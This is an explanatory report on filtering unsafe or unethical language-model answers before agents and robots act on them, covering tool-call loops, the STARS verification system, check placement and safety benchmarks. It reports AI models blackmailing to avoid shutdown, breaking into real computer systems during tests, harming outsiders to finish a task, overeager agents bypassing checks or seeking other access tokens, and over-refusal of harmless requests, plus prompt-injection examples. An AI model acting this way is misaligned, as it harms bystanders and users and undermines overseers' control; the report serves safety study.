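# Filtering unsafe and unethical language-model output before an agent acts on it

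## How an agent turns a language model's answer into action

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. Software agents and robots get instructions for a task from such models and carry them out, so a harmful answer can lead to a harmful action. Engineers try to prevent this with checks. A check is anything that can stop, change or pass on an answer or action before it takes effect, such as a few lines of code or a person who has to press a button before a robot moves.

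### Models, agents and task knowledge

A language model learns from a very large collection of text to estimate how likely each token (a word or a piece of one) is to follow the tokens before it, written P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁). It writes by drawing one token after another from that distribution, so the same prompt can produce quite different answers. For example, "I went to the" may continue with "market" or "beach" (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023, *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*). In *Language Models as a Knowledge Source for Cognitive Agents*, Wray, Kirk and Laird (2021) repeatedly gave OpenAI's model GPT-3 the same prompt about a warehouse that closes at weekends, ending in an unfinished sentence about the staff. One completion sensibly said the staff could not enter the building at weekends, while another said they could not arrive at the start of their shift.

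A language model on its own only produces text. Developers build it into a larger system, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains. That system may include a filter that blocks harmful input or output, and it may include "scaffolding", the software and tools that let the model plan, remember things and affect the world outside the conversation.

With scaffolding of that kind, the system becomes an agent, meaning a program or robot that takes actions towards a goal, here with a language model making some or all of its decisions. Official definitions differ on how independent an agent has to be. The glossary in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) requires that it work with "little to no human oversight", while the OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* requires only "a degree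 of autonomy". The looser definition suits this report better, since a robot that asks its owner before every move is still acting on a model's answer.

Task knowledge is the goal, steps and facts about the setting that an agent needs to know to do a task. Getting this knowledge into agents has long been difficult. Programmers can write it by hand, people can teach it in dialogue, or the agent can learn it from experience, but none of these methods has produced it at scale with little effort, according to *Exploiting Language Models as a Source of Knowledge for Cognitive Agents* (Kirk, Wray and Laird, 2023). A language model can provide very broad knowledge with little effort, but the same paper notes that its answers may be invented, irrelevant, wrong, unethical or unsafe. A candidate answer is a response that the agent has received but not yet acted on.

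Many current agents act by means of tool calls. A tool call is a structured request for an action, such as a shell command, a payment or a robot movement, and it gives the name of the tool and the values to run it with. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the documentation for the company's Claude models, lays out the usual loop:

1. The developer's application sends the model the user's message and a list of available tools.
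2. The model returns a request that names a tool and its arguments.
3. The application runs the operation and sends back the result.
4. The model asks for another tool, gives a final answer or stops for some other reason.

The model "never runs anything on its own". Every action first passes through ordinary program code, which can include a check. However, Anthropic's own servers run web searches and some code execution, and the developer usually sees those calls only after they finish.

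### Why acting on an answer differs from reading it

A person who reads a bad answer can doubt it, ignore it or ask a friend. When an agent acts on the answer, nobody reads it first unless the designer has added a step for that. The Model Context Protocol (2025), a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call, and the July 2026 version keeps the wording. But this recommendation isn't binding, because the standard says "should" here and uses "must" for binding requirements.

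Developers have mostly trained and tested models to be safe in what they write, and it is not obvious that safe writing brings safe acting with it. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested this with 2,304 prompts from finance, healthcare, education and law. They posed each request in three forms: as plain chat, with tools available, and with tools plus some pressure or trickery in the wording. Twenty rules in program code then judged the tool calls. One type of rule, for instance, caught calls that left out a required approval or filled the field with something like "skip approval". The five models refused between 44% and 76% of the harmful requests in chat. The researchers then took only the requests that a model had refused and counted how many led to an unsafe call once the tools were there:

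share = (refused in chat and unsafe with tools) ÷ (refused in chat)

This share ranged from 10% to 52% without any added pressure. Explicit safety reminders in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) helped some models more than others. Compared with neutral instructions, they lowered the share from 25% to 3% for Google's Gemma 3 27B, but only from 63% to 39% for Alibaba's Qwen3-14B.

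These are older models with freely downloadable weights, so the percentages should not be assumed to hold for the strongest systems of late 2026. The comparison is also imperfect because the tool versions of the prompts named particular tools, so the wording changed along with the switch from chat to tools. Even so, a model's refusal in chat is poor evidence that it will refuse to take the matching action, at least in models like these.

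Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, found the same split within single interactions, where the model refused a request in its text but carried it out through a tool call. They caution that the order is not always clear, and that some calls may have been exploratory and made before the refusal. The order hardly matters for a filter that reads only the text, because the text contains a refusal either way.

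### Four answers in a kitchen

Take an invented case. A household robot has instructions to tidy the kitchen of a shared flat. It asks a language model what to do and receives four candidate answers:

- (a) Put the mug in the cupboard.
- (b) Put the dish rack in the cupboard.
- (c) Clear the floor by moving a resident's walking frame to a locked closet.
- (d) Throw away a flatmate's unopened letter.

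Answer (a) is fine. Answer (b) fails because the robot cannot grip the dish rack. Answers (c) and (d) are the problem, because both are politely worded, sound like tidying, and are easy for the robot to carry out. A model could plausibly give answer (c). *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024) reports that taking away a user's mobility aid without permission was the only harmful task that all four tested models marked as acceptable.

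Kirk and colleagues call an answer viable if the agent can understand it, connect it to its surroundings and carry it out. An answer can be viable even if the robot should not act on it. Answers (a), (c) and (d) are all viable, so a robot that tested only for viability would discard the answer about the dish rack and keep the one about the walking frame.

### Three routes from model to agent

How many chances there are to catch such an answer depends on how the agent gets its knowledge. Kirk and colleagues describe three arrangements.

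In indirect extraction, a separate process queries the language model and saves the responses in a knowledge store, which the agent consults later. People can review the store without time pressure. But whoever fills it does not know where the robot will be used, so an entry such as "move obstacles off the floor" may look harmless even though it could lead the robot to take away someone's walking frame.

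In direct extraction, the agent writes its own query, sends it to the model and interprets the response. Kirk and colleagues use this approach. They expect more relevant answers because the agent can include its present situation in the query, including what kind of body it has. They also point out that nobody filling a knowledge store in advance can foresee everything an agent will need, so even an agent with a good store would sometimes have to query the model. However, with direct extraction the agent has to judge the responses itself.

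Direct knowledge encoding puts the model's output into the agent's memory in the agent's own internal format, for example as program code. Other researchers have already used models to write control programs for robots. Kirk and colleagues recommend studying this option but do not pursue it. It looks like the hardest of the three options to make safe, because the agent no longer translates the answer into its own terms before storing it. A safety check would have to be applied either to the code before it enters memory or to the actions that result.

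### The six steps of direct extraction

Wray and colleagues sketched a six-step process for direct extraction in 2021, before they had connected a language model to an agent. The steps are to identify the need, prompt, interpret, verify, encode, and finally apply and refine. The 2023 paper describes a working version built on Soar, a cognitive architecture (a general framework of memories and decision rules for building agents).

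The process starts when the agent detects a gap in its knowledge, such as a missing goal or an unfamiliar word. The 2023 agent queries the language model first and asks a person only if the model's help is insufficient. This order saves the user a lot of tedious explaining, but it also means that people get involved late.

The agent prompts the model by filling in a template. The published example gives the task ("tidy kitchen") and the context (the agent is in the kitchen and aware of a mug in a dish rack). Two worked examples come before it, one about storing office supplies and one about delivering a package, mainly to elicit short, plain sentences. The prompt includes nothing about the people who live in the home, so a model given only this prompt cannot know that one of them needs a walking frame.

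The agent next interprets the response by converting it into its internal representation, which can be difficult. In *Challenges in Grounding Language in the Real World*, Lindes and Skiker (2025) asked ChatGPT for a few simple steps for making scrambled eggs. A cook could easily follow the steps, but Lindes and Skiker judged the language extremely difficult for a typical robot to use because it has a large vocabulary and relies on unstated common-sense knowledge. They propose another layer of translation and show that ChatGPT can do some of it. Given the human instruction "make right around corner of counter", it eventually produced "Walk forward" and "Turn right around counter". The robot then acts on this translation, which a filter applied to the original wording does not check.

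In the verification step, the agent simulates learning from the response to check whether it can parse the words, match them to objects around it and reach the goal with its body. If something fails, the agent tells the model what went wrong and asks again. *Improving Knowledge Extraction from LLMs for Task Learning through Agent Analysis* (Kirk, Wray and colleagues, 2024) describes the same group's STARS system, in which the agent evaluates, repairs and chooses among several candidate responses. The agent can also ask the user whether a goal is right before using it.

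In the encoding step, the agent first carries out the verified answer, which shows in practice whether it suits the task. It then reviews what it did and compiles the review into a new procedure, so that it can do the same thing again without consulting the model. If answer (c) gets through, the robot puts the walking frame in the closet today and also learns a procedure for doing so. Next week it may lock the frame away again without prompting the model, which leaves no text for a filter to check.

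Finally, the agent applies what it has learned, monitors how well it works and refines it. Kirk and colleagues had not explored this step much because they had met no significant problems that required refinement. In practice, the process is less orderly than a list of six steps suggests, and Wray and colleagues expected plenty of backtracking and restarts.

An agent built on tool calls follows a shorter version of the same path. The model's request is already in a structure that software can read, so it needs little interpretation. In Anthropic's outline, the basic loop goes straight from receiving a request to running the tool, so a developer who wants to verify requests first has to add that step.

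### Where a check can stand

A filter can check the text as soon as the response arrives. It needs no access to the robot's cameras or memory, so it can be added to almost any agent, but this also leaves it with little information. For example, the sentence about the walking frame contains no threat or forbidden word for it to detect.

Once the agent has interpreted the answer, a check can examine the goal or plan. At this stage, "walking frame" refers to a particular object in the room, and the plan shows that object ending up behind a locked door. The robot can also find that it cannot lift the dish rack. Whether the check rejects answer (c) depends on what other information it can access. If nothing in the robot's memory connects the frame with a person who needs it, the plan still looks like ordinary tidying.

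A check on the single action examines one tool call or movement, with its actual arguments, just before it runs. For the unopened letter, this may be the last useful moment to check, because the letter can't be recovered once somebody empties the bin. A check here would also catch the cases that Cartagena and Teixeira found, in which harmless text accompanied a harmful tool call. However, it can miss harm that only appears when actions are combined, such as gripping a frame, opening a closet and turning a key, each of which is unremarkable alone.

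The last place for a check is just before the agent writes to its long-term memory. Sumers and colleagues distinguish writing to memory from acting on the outside world, and they consider storing new procedures significantly riskier than storing facts or past episodes, because a faulty procedure can introduce bugs or let the agent subvert its designers' intentions. With indirect extraction, knowledge is stored before anyone acts on it, so this check can prevent even the first harmful act. The Soar agent acts before it stores the knowledge, so the check can only prevent it from repeating a harmful act.

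Wherever a check is placed, it can make two kinds of error. Its false-negative rate, or miss rate, is the share of harmful items it lets through, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it blocks. A check that blocked the letter and the mug but passed the walking frame and the dish rack would miss one of two harmful answers and block one of two harmless ones, so both rates would be 50%. In ordinary use, harmless items far outnumber harmful ones, so even a low false-positive rate is noticeable. The forbidden-action rules that Gupta and colleagues wrote fired on 1.4% to 3.4% of harmless runs, depending on the model. At those rates, a household robot would refuse 14 to 34 of every thousand harmless chores.

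## What makes an answer unsafe or unethical, and where such answers come from

### Five faults

Anyone who builds a check has to decide what it should stop, and "harmful" is too vague a word to build on. An answer can be faulty in at least five ways:

- It is unsafe if carrying it out is likely to injure someone or damage something.
- It is unethical if it wrongs someone, for instance by discriminating against them, deceiving them or invading their privacy.
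- It is unlawful if it breaks a law that applies where the agent is working.
- It is unauthorised if it goes beyond what the user has allowed.
- It is merely wrong if it fails at the task or gets a fact wrong and has none of the other faults.

One answer can have several of these faults. Locking away a resident's walking frame, as in the kitchen example, is unsafe because the resident may fall, and unethical because it takes away their independence. It is also unauthorised, since a request to tidy the kitchen hardly covers it. Throwing away a flatmate's letter injures nobody, but it wrongs the flatmate and may be illegal. Putting the dish rack in the cupboard is a mistake, but it isn't unsafe, unethical or unauthorised.

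An act can be unsafe even if the user asked for it. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, by Rumaisa Azeem, Andrew Hundt, Masoumeh Mansouri and Martim Brandão, draws on earlier work by Khlaaf to distinguish a system that meets its intended goals from one that does not harm its surroundings. A robot that carries a pan of boiling oil to the table at its owner's request has met its goal, but it may burn a child playing on the floor.

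Some discrimination is lawful. Suppose that at a private dinner party, the host's robot stands close to most guests but keeps well away from one who is deaf. Laws against discrimination mostly cover employers, landlords and businesses, and rarely apply to private dinners. The robot has still treated the guest worse because of a disability, which Azeem and colleagues call direct discrimination. If a hotel used the robot in its lobby, the same behaviour might well be unlawful. A check based only on the law would stop the robot at the hotel but not at the dinner.

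Other acts are harmful in one setting and fine almost everywhere else. Moving a stool across a room is usually ordinary tidying, but Azeem and colleagues point out that some blind people arrange their household objects very carefully, and an object in an unexpected place can disrupt their routine. They may also trip over it. The instruction, the robot and the stool are the same in both homes, so the check would need information about who lives there.

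An unauthorised act may do no harm. An agent told to list the subscriptions that are about to expire might also renew them, and the user might be pleased. But the agent would still have spent money without permission, and next month it might renew a subscription the user wanted to drop.

Whether a wrong answer is also unsafe depends on what the answer is for. An oven temperature 50 degrees too low spoils a cake, but it can cause food poisoning if the dish is chicken. Azeem and colleagues mention a similar industrial case, in which a misstated instruction leads a robot to accidentally contaminate food-processing machinery.

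### Harmful to read or harmful to carry out

Some text, such as threats, slurs and encouragement to commit suicide, harms the people who read it. A filter can recognise much of this text from its wording.

Other text does harm only when an agent acts on it. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, tested models with harmful instructions for a hospital robot, including one to show a patient's health records on the room's television. The patient loses their privacy only if the robot carries out the instruction.

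Instructions for making a bomb also cause harm when someone acts on them, and developers have long trained chat models to withhold them. With agents, very ordinary sentences can cause harm in the same way, like the one about the walking frame.

An answer can contain unpleasant text and still lead to a good action. An agent that sorts messages for a forum moderator may quote a slur in its answer and then correctly file the message as abuse. A filter that blocked this answer because of the slur would produce a false positive.

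An agent's writing is sometimes also an action. A false accusation against a neighbour does little harm in the agent's working notes, but if the agent emails it to the neighbour's employer, the neighbour could lose their job. A check on text and a check on actions could both apply here, but only the check on actions would take into account who receives the email.

### Biased and dangerous training text

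Much of the internet text that language models learn from is toxic or dangerous. Lazar (2024), in *Frontier AI Ethics*, writes that after this first stage of training, models reliably reproduce the toxicity. Training a model to be helpful does not solve the problem, because a helpful model would also help someone who asked how to build a bomb. Developers therefore train models further to make harmful answers less likely.

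Bias in a robot's decisions can be harder to notice than a toxic sentence. Azeem and colleagues released their study of it in 2024, and the *International Journal of Social Robotics* published it in 2025. They borrowed a robot-planning method called SayCan, in which the robot has a fixed list of options and a language model estimates how likely each one is as the continuation of a prompt. With i for the prompt and l for the wording of an option, the robot makes this choice:

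choice = the option l with the highest P(l | i)

The full method also multiplies each value by the probability that the robot can carry out the option. The researchers set that probability to 1 throughout, so that only the language model's preference counted.

One prompt describes a robot that can stand close to a person, at a moderate distance or far away, and breaks off just before giving the distance. The researchers varied the described person's gender, ethnicity, nationality, religion, disability and age, and compared the probabilities of the possible endings. Nine of their sixteen prompts asked for a judgement about one person, such as how far to trust them in a factory, how dirty their office would be, how great a security risk they posed or how urgently to rescue them. The other seven made the robot choose between two people, for instance to do the laundry. The researchers ran these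 seven with the two people in both orders and averaged the results, in case a model favoured whoever came first.

This part of the study used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, a small model with freely downloadable weights. GPT-3.5 gave the harmful options a probability near zero for most people, but a high probability for some groups. It put the chance of a dirty room at 80% or more when the occupant was a "gypsy", a child or a person with ADHD, and it assigned low trust to blind, mute and paralysed people. Mistral 7B spread its probabilities more evenly, but it still rated Palestinian, Muslim and Middle Eastern people as high security risks with a probability of at least 70%. It also picked disgust as the robot's facial expression for Christians, Muslims, Jews and Iraqis.

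The researchers also found a bias against "gypsy" but not against "Romani". Both words refer to the same people, so the difference probably comes from how writers have used them, often with "gypsy" as a slur.

The test forced both models to choose, so neither could reply, as a model in conversation might, that someone's religion is no guide to how dangerous they are. The probabilities therefore show what the models associate with a description, not what they would write if they could answer freely. The bias was not always against disadvantaged groups. For example, both models gave low priority to cisgender men in the rescue task.

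These results still make it hard to design a check. The robot's output is a single word such as "far" or "low", which no filter would flag. Comparing the answers for different people reveals the discrimination. A check that processes one answer at a time would at least need the prompt's description of the person.

Stories about AI in the training text also seem to affect behaviour. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, examined fictional dilemmas in which Anthropic's model Claude acts through tools and can, for instance, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They think the model treats such a prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and falls back on what AIs tend to do in science fiction. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The researchers then trained a model on new stories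 about AIs that behave well, and it misbehaved less afterwards, even though none of the stories targeted the situations in the test. This is fairly good evidence that fiction affects behaviour, though it doesn't quite show that stories about badly behaved AIs caused the original misbehaviour.

### Missing knowledge of the situation

A model with decent values can still give a terrible answer if it lacks a fact. Lazar asked ChatGPT, running on GPT-4, to imagine being an assistance robot near a supermarket, where a woman with several shopping bags was reaching for a small child's hand on the way to the car park. The answer identified the danger and favoured carrying the bags over holding the child's hand, because holding the hand might make the parent or child uncomfortable. It also included respecting the woman's wishes if she declined help.

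This is only one anecdote, but it suggests that the problem in the kitchen example comes from what the prompt leaves out. Lazar had described the child, the bags and the car park. The published kitchen prompt doesn't mention the residents, so even an equally sensitive model wouldn't know there was anyone to consider.

False information can do more damage than missing information. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during security tests. The models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them on the open internet. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents, but no others of similar or greater severity.

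Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes that summer's incidents to a failure of operational security and to two problems in the models, namely motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The configuration error also mattered, since the exercise called for breaking into a simulated server. Better information might therefore have prevented some of the harm, but Anthropic did not think it would have been enough.

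The same false information can also make a check fail. If the check's instructions also describe the servers as simulated, an attack on a real company looks like part of the exercise.

### Requests for harm

Often the user asks for something harmful and the model complies. Azeem and colleagues also tested this, using commands based on research and on FBI reports about technology-based abuse such as stalking. They set the commands in everyday situations, such as helping in a kitchen or assisting an older adult at home. According to King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* (2025), every model approved at least one command that could cause serious harm. Several models rated it "acceptable" or "feasible" for a robot to intimidate office workers with a kitchen knife, photograph someone in the shower without consent or steal credit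 card information.

"Feasible" is the weaker of the two verdicts, since it may mean only that a robot arm can hold a knife. But if the software around the model treats it as permission to go ahead, the result is the same as with the stronger verdict.

The models also overwhelmingly approved the command to take away a mobility aid, such as a wheelchair, crutch or cane. King's College London reports that people who rely on these aids compare losing one to having a leg broken. Perhaps the models failed to reject the command because it contains no violent word. Taking someone's cane sounds more like moving an object than committing a crime such as brandishing a knife.

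The models in this study, GPT-3.5 (2022) and Mistral 7B (2023), are several generations old and are not a fair guide to the strongest systems of late 2026.

Nakao and Takemoto ran a larger and more recent test, with 72 models released between January 2024 and April 2026. Their 270 instructions cover nine kinds of misconduct by a hospital robot, with 30 instructions for each:

- delaying an emergency response
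- discriminating between patients
- touching patients inappropriately or abusing them
- giving wrong treatment
- violating privacy
- damaging hospital infrastructure
- obstructing staff
- stealing supplies
- tampering with medical devices

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote most of the instructions. It refused to write them for three of the nine categories, even after five attempts, so the researchers switched to the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, which complied.

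Each model received a description of a simulated patient room with three patients, a nurse and a visitor. It also received a list of 11 robot skills and a single instruction. It could refuse, or it could return commands for the robot, which a mock server then confirmed as if a robot had carried them out. No real robot moved. Another model, GPT-5.4, compared each record with the American Medical Association's Principles of Medical Ethics. The main measure was simple:

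violation rate = (responses that violate at least one principle) ÷ (harmful instructions given)

On average, the 72 models violated the principles on 54.4% of the 270 instructions, with a range from 6.3% (17 instructions) to 98.1%. The median was 23.7% for models that companies offer only through their own services and 72.8% for models with downloadable weights. Claude models averaged 13.5%, Google's Gemini 28.0%, OpenAI's GPT 36.9% and Meta's Llama 80.7%. Newer models committed fewer violations, as did larger ones among those with downloadable weights. This trend suggests that today's best models would have lower violation rates than these averages, although developers of cheap robots may well choose small models that run on the robot itself.

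The models tended to refuse theft and vandalism more often than delaying an emergency response or tampering with a device. One of the device instructions is for the robot to turn up the oxygen on a life-support machine immediately. This is a problem, though it sounds helpful, because nobody with medical authority has ordered it. A model can detect this only if its input identifies the speaker. Some of the counted violations are therefore debatable, since a doctor at the bedside could properly give the same order.

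A model could score well on this test by refusing everything. To rule that out, the researchers had GPT-5.4 rewrite all 270 instructions as harmless ones of similar length and structure. The models refused 11.9% of these on average, and there was no overall link between refusing harmful instructions and refusing harmless ones. Within the Claude and Gemini families, however, the safer versions tended to refuse more harmless requests. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5% of them, which would make a robot impractical on a hospital ward.

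Two simple remedies did little to make the models safer. Further training on medical material improved safety in 7 of 14 comparisons, no better than chance. The researchers also added reminders to be a responsible AI to the 17 models with violation rates above 80%, placing them before the standing instructions and after each harmful request. The average violation rate fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%. In one small medical model, the same reminders raised refusals of harmless requests from 7.0% to 96.3%, which made it useless as an attendant.

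A model judged the responses behind these figures, and the researchers found its scores broadly consistent with a human check of 45 responses. They also switched off extended reasoning in nearly all the models tested, and some of those models might behave better with it on.

### When the user means no harm

Agents also do harm when the user's request is innocent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes a guard for the company's coding agent, gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: overeager behaviour, honest mistakes, prompt injection and a misaligned model.

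An overeager agent understands what the user wants and tries to help, but does more than the user would approve of. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are separate lines of work in a software project, and can exist on the user's computer and on a shared server. The agent listed the branches on the server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern. The user may have meant only the local ones.

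Another agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens (strings that work like passwords). A third tried to post a possibly confidential script on an outside website to get help with debugging. A fourth failed a safety check before a software release and tried again with an option that skips the check.

Anthropic says this behaviour is tricky to catch because there is no hostile reasoning behind it. Each step looks like competent problem-solving. Similarly, if someone found the spare key to a locked office and used it, a colleague might consider that resourceful or might report it to security. Which reaction is right depends on what the person had permission to do, and the colleague can't tell that from the act alone.

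An agent makes an honest mistake when it misjudges how far the effects of its action will reach. It may think that a database is for testing when other people depend on it, or that a branch is its own when it isn't. One user asked the agent to "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared group of computers. The agent looked up the running jobs and tried to delete the one with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. The agent was also somewhat overeager, since it could have asked which job the user meant.

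In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a file, a web page or the output of a tool, and the agent reads them and follows them instead of the user. A file might contain an instruction to send the project's passwords to a certain web address "for validation", or an online recipe might contain an extra line instructing a household robot to unlock the front door. The candidate answer can then be unsafe even if the user's request is harmless and the model has no bad tendencies of its own.

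The last reason on Anthropic's list is a misaligned model, which typically means one that pursues a goal of its own. According to the auto mode article, Anthropic does not currently see this in practice. Later events make misalignment harder to distinguish from overeagerness. The UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network in a security exercise. The testers had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the usual safeguards against cyberattacks. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A model that harms outsiders to finish its assigned task is not pursuing a goal of its own, but "trying to help" describes its behaviour too favourably.

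Milder cases also occur in everyday work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. The company judged that these cases had minimal real-world effects and were much less severe than the break-ins. But as with the subscriptions, an unauthorised act can be a fault even if it has little effect.

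The cause may not matter much to someone blocking a single action. Anthropic says this about its own list, since the defence in all four cases is to stop the action. The list leaves out users who want to cause harm. That is understandable for a coding tool that treats its user as the source of permission, but it would be a serious gap for a hospital robot that takes orders from anyone in the room.

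### Why safety training leaves work for a check

Many of these faults originate in the model, and developers have had real success fixing them there. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes two responses and a person picks the better one. A second model learns to predict these choices, and the developer then trains the first model to produce responses that the second rates highly. Lazar credits this method, and a variant in which an AI picks the better response, with allowing developers to offer chatbots to millions of people without the scandals that ended earlier ones.

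Lazar doubts that this success will carry over fully to agents. The method works well for text because the raters judge exactly what the developer wants to improve. An agent also acts in the world, so rating only its words during training leaves out part of its behaviour. The stakes are also higher with agents. Researchers have shown that a little extra training can remove a model's safe behaviour.

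Kutasov and colleagues found evidence of this gap in Anthropic's models. When the company trained its Claude 4 models, nearly all of their harmlessness training was chat without tools. That had been enough when people used models mainly for conversation, but not for the dilemmas in which Claude acts through tools.

The researchers first tried to reduce the misbehaviour by training the model on cases like those in the test. They generated thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI avoided the unethical option. Training on these reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When they added reasoning about ethics to the example responses, the rate fell to about 3%. Examples that explained why an action was wrong seem to have helped more than examples that only showed another AI avoiding it.

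Training directly on cases like those in the test lowered the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such cases, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it still misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training. This kind of training can make matters worse for the developer, because it removes the visible misbehaviour and leaves much of the underlying problem in place.

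A different dataset worked better. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives thoughtful advice, with no tools involved. Training on around 3 million tokens of this data cut misbehaviour in the test to about zero, compared with about 85 million tokens for the larger set of test-like cases. The resulting model also did better on an older version of the audit. Adding tool descriptions to the existing harmlessness training helped too, even though the tools weren't useful for the requests. Better training can therefore considerably narrow the gap between how a model behaves in chat and how it behaves when it acts.

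It is still uncertain how far such improvements extend. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from the Anthropic team that studies the internal workings of models, says that Anthropic increasingly needs this research to anticipate how training will shape its models' alignment. This suggests that Anthropic cannot yet predict those effects reliably. A method may transfer from advice to blackmail scenarios and still fail in a setting that nobody has thought to test.

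Developers also have a harder time noticing such failures. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A developer who checks the written reasoning for signs of trouble will therefore see less of what led to an action.

Even perfect training would leave some of the faults from the start of this section in place, because avoiding them depends on facts about the immediate situation. A model can learn in training that robots should not take away walking frames, but not that the frame by the fridge belongs to someone who needs it today. It also can't learn in training whether a user giving a particular instruction means the branches on the laptop or the ones on the server. Somebody has to look for these facts where the agent is working before it acts.

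## Verification by the agent itself

The agent can do some of the checking itself by testing a candidate answer against what it knows before acting on it. It has information that the language model lacks, such as which words it can parse, which objects its camera shows and what its arm can lift. The STARS system, for example, is good at finding answers that a robot cannot carry out, but its designers did not build it to detect unsafe or unethical ones.

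### Four requirements

Kirk and colleagues require four things of an answer:

1. It is interpretable, so the agent can parse the sentence and knows the words.
2. It is situated, so the agent can match every object in the answer to something it perceives.
3. It is matched to the agent's body and abilities. Models learn mostly from text about people, and a robot with one arm cannot do everything a person can.
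4. It is aligned with the individual user's preferences and values. Some people keep cereal in the cupboard, for instance, and others keep it in the pantry.

An answer is viable if it meets the first three requirements. The researchers call a viable answer "reasonable" if it would suit some user, and "situationally relevant" if it suits the agent's actual user. For example, keeping cereal in the pantry is reasonable in most homes, but it is situationally relevant only in a home where people keep it there.

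An agent can test the first three requirements by itself because they concern its own abilities and surroundings, but it has to ask the user about the fourth.

### One mug, step by step

STARS stands for Search Tree, Analyze and Repair, and Selection. In their technical appendix, Kirk and colleagues trace how the system decides what to do with a mug in a dish rack.

The agent starts with the model's most probable answer, that the mug should be in the dishwasher and the dishwasher turned on. Wherever a token had a probability below 90%, the agent tries each alternative above 5% and has the model finish the sentence from there. For example, the model gave "dish" a probability of 48%, "cup" 27% and "cabinet" 21%. Following such branches to a limited depth produced 13 possible goals for the mug.

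The agent then simulates learning from each goal, using the same parser and knowledge that it uses to perform a task. Nine of the 13 goals failed. The parser could not interpret four of them and did not know the word "started" in a fifth. Another goal mentioned a cabinet that the robot could not see. The last three asked for something impossible with the dish rack. One was to put it in the cupboard, but the robot cannot grip it. The other two required it to be empty, but the robot applies "empty" only to things that hold liquid. Some of these failures reflect the robot's limits more than the model's.

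Next, the agent tries to repair some of the failed answers by sending each one back to the model with a specific objection, such as "No. Cannot see a cabinet." The model's new answers included a closed drawer and a sink full of water. The agent analyses these new answers too, and stops after two repair attempts.

The agent gave the six remaining viable goals to a second model as a numbered list and asked which was the most reasonable. The second model correctly chose to have the mug in the cupboard and the cupboard closed. The older method, which picks the answer with the most probable wording, would have left the mug in the dish rack.

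Finally, the agent asks the user whether the chosen goal is right. If the user says no, the agent removes that goal and selects again. After five questions, or when the options run out, the user has to describe the goal.

### Results in three simulated tasks

Kirk and colleagues tested STARS with a simulated one-armed robot that had to tidy a kitchen, store groceries and organise an office. GPT-3 wrote and repaired the answers, and GPT-4 selected among them. The baseline used similar prompts but had no search tree, analysis, repair or selection by a model. The score was simple:

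completion = (objects and doors in the state the user wanted) ÷ (all objects and doors scored)

The kitchen had 35 objects to put away and 5 places to leave closed, so a score of 77.5% means 31 of these 40 ended up as the user wanted.

| Task | Baseline | STARS without oversight | STARS with oversight | Answers not viable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy kitchen | 52.5% | 77.5% | 100% | over 70% |
| Store groceries | 66.7% | 94.4% | 100% | 58% |
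| Organise office | 35.7% | 92.9% | 100% | 85% |

The search tree did not help on its own. In the office, adding analysis and repair raised its score from 21.4% to 64.3%, and adding selection raised it to 92.9%. In the kitchen, selection added nothing to analysis and repair, mainly because the agent could not tell a clean mug from a dirty one. When the researchers told GPT-4 a few facts, including that dishes on the table were dirty, completion rose to 92.5%.

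The real gain was less effort for the user. In the kitchen, the user needed 127 words instead of 403, and most of the replies were a plain yes or no. The 100% scores are less impressive than they look, because a user who rejected every proposal had to state the right goal, and the baseline also reached 100% with this kind of help.

The researchers ran STARS ten times on each task without oversight, and completion varied little, but they report only one run for each of the other conditions. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes than GPT-3, but the share of viable answers also depends on the robot. Lindes and Skiker expected ChatGPT's 2025 recipe for scrambled eggs to be too hard for a typical robot's parser, even with this kind of verification.

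### Whether the robot can and whether it should

The three viability tests check whether the robot can do something, not whether it should. Of the four answers in the kitchen example, they reliably stop only (b), the one about the dish rack.

Answer (c) passes if the robot can recognise the walking frame and the closet and can move the frame. If the parser's vocabulary did not include "locked", it would reject the answer, but for a reason unrelated to the resident. Answer (d) can pass too. In the real experiment, the robot was supposed to put a newspaper in the recycling bin, and an unopened letter is no harder to pick up and drop.

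Used as a safety check, the viability tests would miss both harmful answers and block one of the two harmless ones, for a false-negative rate of 100% and a false-positive rate of 50%. This scoring is a little unfair because the tests serve another purpose, but a developer who relied on them for safety would get these results.

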